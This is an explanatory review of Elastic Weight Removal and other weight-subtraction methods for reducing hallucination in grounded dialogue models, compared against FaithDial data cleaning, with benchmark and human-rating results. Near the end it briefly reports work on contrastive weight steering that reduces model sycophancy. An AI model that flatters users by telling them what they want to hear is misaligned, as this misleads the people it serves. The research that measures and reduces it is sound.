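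The human ratings on WoW are the paper's best evidence for EWR. Raters found 96.8% of replies attributable with CTRL and EWR, against 88.8% with CTRL and task arithmetic. Both methods start from the same model, and this eight-point gap is much more convincing than the 1.3-point gap on the Critic. EWR's lead over Quark is only 3.7 points.

On DSTC9, the combination with EWR leads the one with task arithmetic by one point, or one reply in a hundred. Daheim and colleagues report that EWR's lead is statistically significant there too, but it is too small to support a strong conclusion. Quark did worse than plain Flan-T5 on this dataset, perhaps because of the unreliable labels.

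Agreement among the raters was moderate. Fleiss' κ was 0.61 for attributability, 0.51 for cooperativeness and 0.53 for paraphrasing, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The raters were trained and had written instructions, but they still often disagreed about whether a document supported a reply.

The raters judged EWR only in combination with CTRL or with the abstractiveness expert, so the comparison between plain EWR and plain task arithmetic relies entirely on automatic metrics.

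On WoW, CTRL with EWR was more faithful than plain Flan-T5, but it scored lower on cooperativeness (1.50, down from 1.74) and paraphrasing (1.08, down from 1.19). The paraphrasing scores mean that raters saw real rewording in about one reply in twelve, down from about one in five.

The drop in cooperativeness is harder to interpret because raters scored cooperativeness only for replies they had judged attributable. The Flan-T5 average covers about 72% of its replies and the average for CTRL with EWR about 97%, so the two figures describe different sets of conversations. Stock phrases also raise scores. DSTC9 replies score much higher than WoW replies partly because so many of them end with an offer of further help.

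### Faithfulness against copying

CTRL directly encourages copying, because one of its two labels is for high word overlap. EWR adds no such label, but it raised Density in all twelve comparisons that Daheim and colleagues report, across two datasets, two model sizes and three starting models (Flan-T5, CaPE and CTRL). As they gradually increased EWR's λ from zero, the Critic score fell, Density rose and BLEU declined slightly.

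In one of the paper's examples from DSTC9, a customer asks whether a restaurant serves alcohol, and the document lists only beer and wine. Flan-T5's answer, "No, they only serve beer and wine", contradicts itself. With EWR, the answer becomes "Yes, they serve beer and wine". Daheim and colleagues found that Flan-T5 often opened with a yes or no that suited the type of question, regardless of what the document contained, and that EWR made such contradictions rarer.

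In the other example, a customer asks about the size limit for pets on a train. The document gives two numbered options, keeping the pet on a short lead or carrying it in a basket of a certain size. Flan-T5 mentions only the basket. EWR gives both options, and its reply is more complete and more faithful. But the reply begins "1 Pets must be kept on a short lead or 2 carried", with the list numbers copied into the sentence in a way no human agent would write.

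Hallucination can be reduced without increasing copying. On WoW, task arithmetic lowered both the 250M model's Critic score and its Density, a measure of copying, which fell from 12.4 to 11.1, whereas EWR raised Density to 13.5. The gain is less certain than it looks, because Q2 stayed flat and F1 fell from 78.6 to 74.4. The model could have reworded the document more or used it less. Human ratings give some support to the first explanation, since adding task arithmetic to CTRL on WoW raised both attributability and paraphrasing. On DSTC9, however, task arithmetic increased copying too.

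In the 2023 version of the paper, Daheim and colleagues also measure copying. They take the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the document, allowing gaps, and divide its length by the reply's length. More faithful models generally copy more by this measure, but CTRL with EWR has a better Critic score than Quark and copies less.

The abstractiveness expert is meant to reduce copying. With the anti-expert's λ held fixed, a range of values for the expert's λ gave the 250M model both a lower Critic score and a lower Density than plain Flan-T5 on WoW. Human raters saw the same pattern, but the improvements were small. Attributable replies rose from 72.3% to 75.1%, which was not statistically significant, and paraphrasing rose from 1.19 to 1.25. Cooperativeness still fell, from 1.74 to 1.62.

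On DSTC9, the expert raised attributability from 89.7% to 94.7%, but paraphrasing, which it was mainly meant to increase, fell from 1.71 to 1.49. Daheim and colleagues attribute the drop to how they chose the expert's training examples. A customer-service reply can have low Density because it ends with a long follow-up question, even if the part that answers the customer is copied word for word. An expert trained on such replies learns to ask follow-up questions instead of rewording the document.

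### Limits that the authors state

Daheim and colleagues always supplied the correct document in their experiments. They also acknowledge testing only English data, though they expect the method to work similarly in other languages, and trying only a few ways of making training examples for the experts and anti-experts.

They also tested no model above a billion parameters, because they had many methods to compare on several datasets. Production models often have tens of billions, and the two sizes they tested give little idea of the results at that scale. Plain Flan-T5 hallucinated slightly more on WoW at 780M than at 250M (26.7 against 24.3), which surprised them. EWR's reduction grew with size, from 6.2 points to 9.8, but task arithmetic's grew from 4.9 to 10.0, so EWR had no advantage over task arithmetic at the larger size on that dataset.

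## Can subtracting weights replace cleaning the training data?

In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues wrote that "modeling solutions alone cannot remedy the hallucination problem". They argued that models imitate their data, so someone has to fix the data. A year later, two of them, Dziri and Ponti, co-wrote the EWR paper with Daheim and others. It treats subtracting weights as an approximate substitute for deleting the hallucinated examples. If the approximation were good enough, nobody would need to rewrite those examples by hand.

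Even perfect removal would do less than cleaning, though. FaithDial's workers replaced each bad reply with a good one, whereas removal would only give you the model you'd get by deleting the bad replies, which make up about 71% of the replies in WoW. Dziri and colleagues rejected deletion because it either breaks the thread of a conversation or throws out whole dialogues. Subtraction avoids that problem, but it still doesn't show the model what a good reply looks like.

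EWR also depends on the cleaning project. Besides using FaithDial's labels and the Critic, Daheim and colleagues use FaithDial itself as a test set.

### What cleaning achieved

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned T5, the Google model on which Flan-T5 is based, once on WoW and once on FaithDial. They then tested both versions on WoW and had three workers rate 200 replies from each:

| T5, tested on WoW | Trained on WoW | Trained on FaithDial |
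| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic ↓ | 57.9 | 7.7 |
| Hallucinated, according to humans ↓ | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| F1 against the knowledge | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| Cooperativeness (1–4) ↑ | 2.96 | 3.54 |
| Abstractiveness (1–4) ↑ | 1.90 | 2.67 |
| Engagingness (1–4) ↑ | 1.39 | 2.78 |

Training on FaithDial halved human-judged hallucination and made the replies more cooperative and less like copies of the snippet. With EWR, human raters found the replies less cooperative in every comparison. This difference is expected, since FaithDial's workers wrote thousands of faithful replies that were also pleasant to read, and an anti-expert provides no such examples.

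The improvement from training on FaithDial carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, raters found 41.0% of the FaithDial-trained model's replies hallucinated, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. Cooperativeness was somewhat lower on both datasets.

Training on cleaned data also teaches a model to admit ignorance. On 200 questions that the knowledge couldn't answer, raters accepted 83.2% of the replies from the best FaithDial-trained model and 33.3% from a WoW-trained one. The two models also used different training objectives, so the data may not explain the whole gap. EWR models can admit ignorance too. In one WoW example, a user asks whether a woman has been vegan all her life, and the snippet mentions only that many people object to eating meat. Flan-T5 guesses that she hasn't been vegan for long, but the EWR model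 replies that it doesn't know. Daheim and colleagues don't report how often EWR models give such replies.

Cleaning the data costs much more than swapping documents. Dziri and colleagues paid their workers about $17 to $18 an hour and spent several months on trial rounds.

### Why the two sets of scores can't be ranked

Cleaning lowered the Critic score on WoW from 57.9 to 7.7, and EWR lowered it from 24.3 to 18.1. Both starting scores are for a T5-family model trained and tested on WoW, but they differ by more than 30 points, which is much larger than the effect of EWR. The newer base model probably explains some of that difference, and how the teams generated replies may explain some more.

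The baseline also matters for the claim about modelling solutions, which looked weaker in 2022 than they did a year later. In the 2022 FaithDial study, adding CTRL's control tokens to a WoW-trained T5 barely changed its Critic score on FaithDial's test set (46.5 to 45.2). In the 2023 EWR study, the same technique lowered Flan-T5's score on WoW from 24.3 to 10.3.

The EWR paper comes closer to a fair comparison. The 250M Flan-T5 scores 0.3 on the Critic (lower is better) when trained and tested on FaithDial, and 18.1 when trained and tested on WoW and edited with EWR. FaithDial's test conversations are edited WoW conversations, so the topics and snippets overheap heavily. However, the earlier bot turns in FaithDial are already faithful, which makes it easier for the model to stay faithful. The EWR model is also better on Q2, scoring 78.0 against 66.4 for the model trained on FaithDial. Settling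 the matter would require training one model on FaithDial and another on WoW, applying EWR to the second, and having the same people rate both on the same conversations, which neither team did.

### Subtraction on data that is already clean

Daheim and colleagues also applied both kinds of subtraction to the model trained on FaithDial, using an anti-expert trained on swapped documents:

| Flan-T5 250M on FaithDial | Critic ↓ | Q2 ↑ | BERTScore ↑ | F1 ↑ | BLEU ↑ |
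| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.3 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 73.7 | 15.1 |
| TA | 0.1 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 15.3 |
| EWR | 0.1 | 66.4 | 81.7 | 75.0 | 14.9 |

"Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful Dialogue Generation" presents this as evidence that EWR can improve faithfulness even after cleaning. The evidence is weak. The test set has 3,539 replies, so the drop in the Critic score means about 4 flagged replies instead of about 11. Q2 didn't change, and the small rise in F1 could come from extra copying.

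The task arithmetic row is more informative because subtracting the whole task vector lowered Q2 by 8.9 points and F1 by 6.1, even though there was almost no hallucination left to remove. EWR avoided that damage, as the Fisher weighting is supposed to ensure. Daheim and colleagues used λ = 1 for task arithmetic on every dataset, and a smaller value might have avoided the damage too.

### How far to trust the Critic

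A Critic score of 0.3 would suggest that cleaning had solved the problem. Human ratings in the FaithDial study suggest otherwise. These are its results for T5 models on FaithDial's test set:

| Training data | Method | Critic | Hallucinated, according to humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WoW | Plain | 46.5 | 55.8% |
| WoW | CTRL | 45.2 | 44.2% |
| WoW | Loss truncation | 41.4 | 42.5% |
| FaithDial | Plain | 4.3 | 23.2% |
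| FaithDial | CTRL | 5.7 | 20.8% |
| FaithDial | Loss truncation | 4.0 | 24.2% |
| FaithDial | InfoNCE | 1.4 | 19.9% |

(InfoNCE is an extra training objective that teaches the model to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones.)

The Critic roughly agrees with the human raters on models trained on WoW, but it misses most of the hallucinations they found in models trained on FaithDial. The best model scored 1.4 on the Critic, while humans judged 19.9% of its replies hallucinated.

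The Critic's training data probably explains this. Rewritten replies appear there only as faithful examples, so a classifier can label many replies correctly just by recognising their style, in which the bot claims no hobbies or personal tastes. A model trained on FaithDial picks up that style, so the Critic can classify its remaining errors as faithful.

EWR could benefit in a similar way if the WoW anti-expert learned from the same labels as the Critic, but the EWR paper describes the anti-expert's data in two ways. In the main text, the WoW anti-expert learns from the human labels. An appendix describes hallucination anti-experts in general as trained on the full training set with the documents swapped, which would involve no labels.

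The human ratings on WoW are the best reply to this worry. Subtracting each model's attributable share from 100% gives a human estimate to set beside the Critic:

| Model (250M, WoW) | Critic | Not attributable, according to humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 | 24.3 | 27.7% |
| CTRL | 10.3 | 14.5% |
| CTRL + TA | 8.9 | 11.2% |
| CTRL + EWR | 5.7 | 3.2% |
| Quark | 7.9 | 6.9% |

The human and Critic rates of unsupported replies never differ by more than about four points, and both rank the five models in the same order. If EWR mainly exploited the Critic's errors, humans should have found more unsupported replies than the Critic did, but for CTRL with EWR they found fewer.

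Q2, which doesn't use FaithDial's labels, gives weaker support because EWR raised it by only 1.8 points on WoW. Dziri and colleagues suspect that Q2 works poorly on partly hallucinated replies, which are common in WoW. On DSTC9 the gain was 16.1 points, and shared labels can't explain it because the anti-expert there used swapped documents.

### Retraining as the target

Whether subtraction amounts to "data removal" depends on how close the edited model comes to one retrained without the bad data. In the gradient-matching paper, which shares three of its five authors with the EWR paper, Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues define the retrained model as the target and derive a formula for approaching it.

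They start from the fact that the gradient of a model's training objective is zero once training has converged. This gives one equation each for the original model, the anti-expert and the retrained model that nobody has. Combining the three shows that the error of task arithmetic depends on how much the loss gradients differ between these models. The gradients at the retrained model are unknown, so the derivation approximates them with a straight line, using the curvature of the loss. Written for a single weight, the result is

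θ′ = θ0 − α · ((h0 + f) / h) · τ

Here α is a scaling factor like λ, and f is the Fisher information of the anti-expert on the bad data. The term h is the curvature of the loss on the data to be kept, so weights that matter more for that data move less. The last term, h0, is the strength of a penalty that keeps the anti-expert close to the original model during training. For linear regression with α = 1, the formula is exact and matches a 1977 result by the statistician Dennis Cook on the effect of deleting data points. For a neural network, it is an approximation.

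The formula multiplies only the task vector, so a weight that the anti-expert didn't change stays the same, whereas EWR shrinks it. The two methods also protect useful weights at different stages. If you use one Fisher estimate f0 for both h0 and h, the multiplier becomes 1 + f/f0. A weight that matters only for ordinary dialogue then gets the full task arithmetic step, whereas EWR would barely change it. The penalty has already protected that weight by keeping its τ small while the anti-expert was training.

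Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues write that, given their derivation, computing the Fisher at the task vector, as EWR does, "appears to be an odd choice". They also note that EWR differs from other methods in scaling the original weights. The NAACL version of the EWR paper addresses the first criticism by reporting that both choices of where to compute the Fisher performed similarly, but it keeps the scaling without justification.

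The derivation assumes that the anti-expert learns from data that the original model also learned from. Swapped documents break this assumption, because the model never trained on those pairs. Subtracting such an anti-expert may still reduce hallucination, but there is no retrained model for the result to approximate. The hallucination experiment in the gradient-matching paper used swapped documents anyway:

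| WoW | Unedited | TA | Gradient matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic, 250M ↓ | 27.5 | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| Critic, 780M ↓ | 31.5 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| BLEU, 250M ↑ | 17.3 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| BLEU, 780M ↑ | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.0 |

The new formula beats task arithmetic at both model sizes, by one point at one and three at the other. But task arithmetic's own results are the most surprising. It halved the smaller model's Critic score here, while in the EWR paper it cut the score by only a fifth (24.3 to 19.4) with the same λ of 1. Its final score here was also lower than the 18.1 that EWR reached in that paper, despite starting from a worse model.

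So the difference must come from the models used in the subtraction. The dialogue model trained for one epoch instead of ten, and the anti-expert trained for one instead of five, with the penalty. The penalty is probably not the main reason, since the paper reports similarly good merging results without it. Short training is a more likely reason, since Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues found in their image experiments that fewer epochs worked better, especially for task arithmetic, perhaps because long training moves the copies too far from the original. Swapped documents may also have helped, if the EWR paper's WoW runs used human labels, but Daheim and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of data.

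Nobody has separated these causes. Still, changing how the models were trained seems to have had a far larger effect than Fisher weighting, which added 1.3 points on WoW. The table has no row for EWR, so it's unknown whether EWR would have kept any lead over task arithmetic in the new set-up.

The same paper also reports an experiment on removing toxicity from GPT-2, where the weighting helped mostly by limiting the rise in perplexity. Task arithmetic and gradient matching left nearly the same share of toxic outputs (13.1% and 12.8%), but task arithmetic raised perplexity from 24.9 to 30.3, while gradient matching raised it only to 26.9.

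### Later tests of weight subtraction

Most later work uses subtraction for unlearning, or making a model forget particular texts or facts. *MUSE* (2024), an unlearning benchmark, compares methods against a model retrained without the data, which the EWR paper does not do. On its news articles, the original model scored 58.4 for verbatim memorisation and the retrained model scored 20.8. Plain task-vector subtraction barely reduced the score, to 57.2.

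The anti-expert's starting point may be to blame. *MUSE* built its task vector from a model that had already memorised the articles and so had little left to learn from them. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) argues that a vector built this way mixes the signal of the unwanted data with what the model already knows, and reports much better forgetting with earlier checkpoints. EWR builds its anti-expert from a dialogue model that already hallucinates, so the same criticism could apply. But EWR targets a habit of ignoring documents rather than memorised articles, and it did reduce that habit.

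The closest relative of EWR is PerTA. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked at the 30 weights that subtraction would increase most when removing facts about a few fictional authors. For most of them, the subtraction also pushed the model towards forgetting authors it was supposed to remember. Their remedy is

θ′ = θ − w(θAE − θ0), with w = f / (f + fr)

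where θ is the model to be edited, θ0 is the model before it learned any of the authors, and f and fr measure a weight's importance for the facts to forget and the facts to retain. This w has the same form as EWR's, but it scales only the task vector, so nothing shrinks. As Cai and colleagues write the algorithm, it squares the average gradient instead of averaging the squares, so positive and negative slopes can cancel and the result isn't strictly the Fisher.

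PerTA consistently beat plain subtraction on two unlearning benchmarks, and in many cases it also beat methods that retrain the model to forget. These results support weighting each parameter separately, but they give less support for using Fisher information to set the weights, because a version using the absolute gradient also worked well. As with EWR, the choice of model used to compute the gradients made almost no difference.

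Subtraction can work on a 7B model, but it also affects more than its target. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), subtracting a vector for one text from Phi-3-small cut the model's word overlap with that text by 56%. Overlap also fell by 21% for a less related text and by 42% for a closely related one, based on the printed scores, although the paper gives the latter figure as 52%. Faithful and hallucinated dialogue are similar, so some loss of conversational skill is hard to avoid.

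In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) offer a way to predict such trouble by measuring, before any editing, how much the unwanted and wanted data overlap in the model's internal activations. They find that subtraction doesn't work when the two can't be separated, such as when the data to be removed is a random subset of the training examples. Their tests are mostly on image classifiers, with a preliminary one on a 3B language model. Many WoW replies mix supported and unsupported content in one sentence, which might make them hard to separate too.

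Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger apply the idea to broader behaviour in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtract one set of weight changes from the other, and add the resulting direction to a model's weights or subtract it from them. This method, contrastive weight steering, reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It often generalised further than steering the model's activations while it runs, although large enough weight changes still damage general abilities. It also partly reversed sycophancy that a model had picked up during fine-tuning on another task, while preserving the model's gains on that task.

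The arithmetic is the same as CaPE's, with the same scale for every weight and no Fisher information. Whatever both copies learn, such as the format of the training examples, largely cancels in the subtraction. EWR has only an anti-expert, so this cancellation can't happen, and it relies on the Fisher weights to preserve the dialogue skills that the anti-expert shares with the original model.
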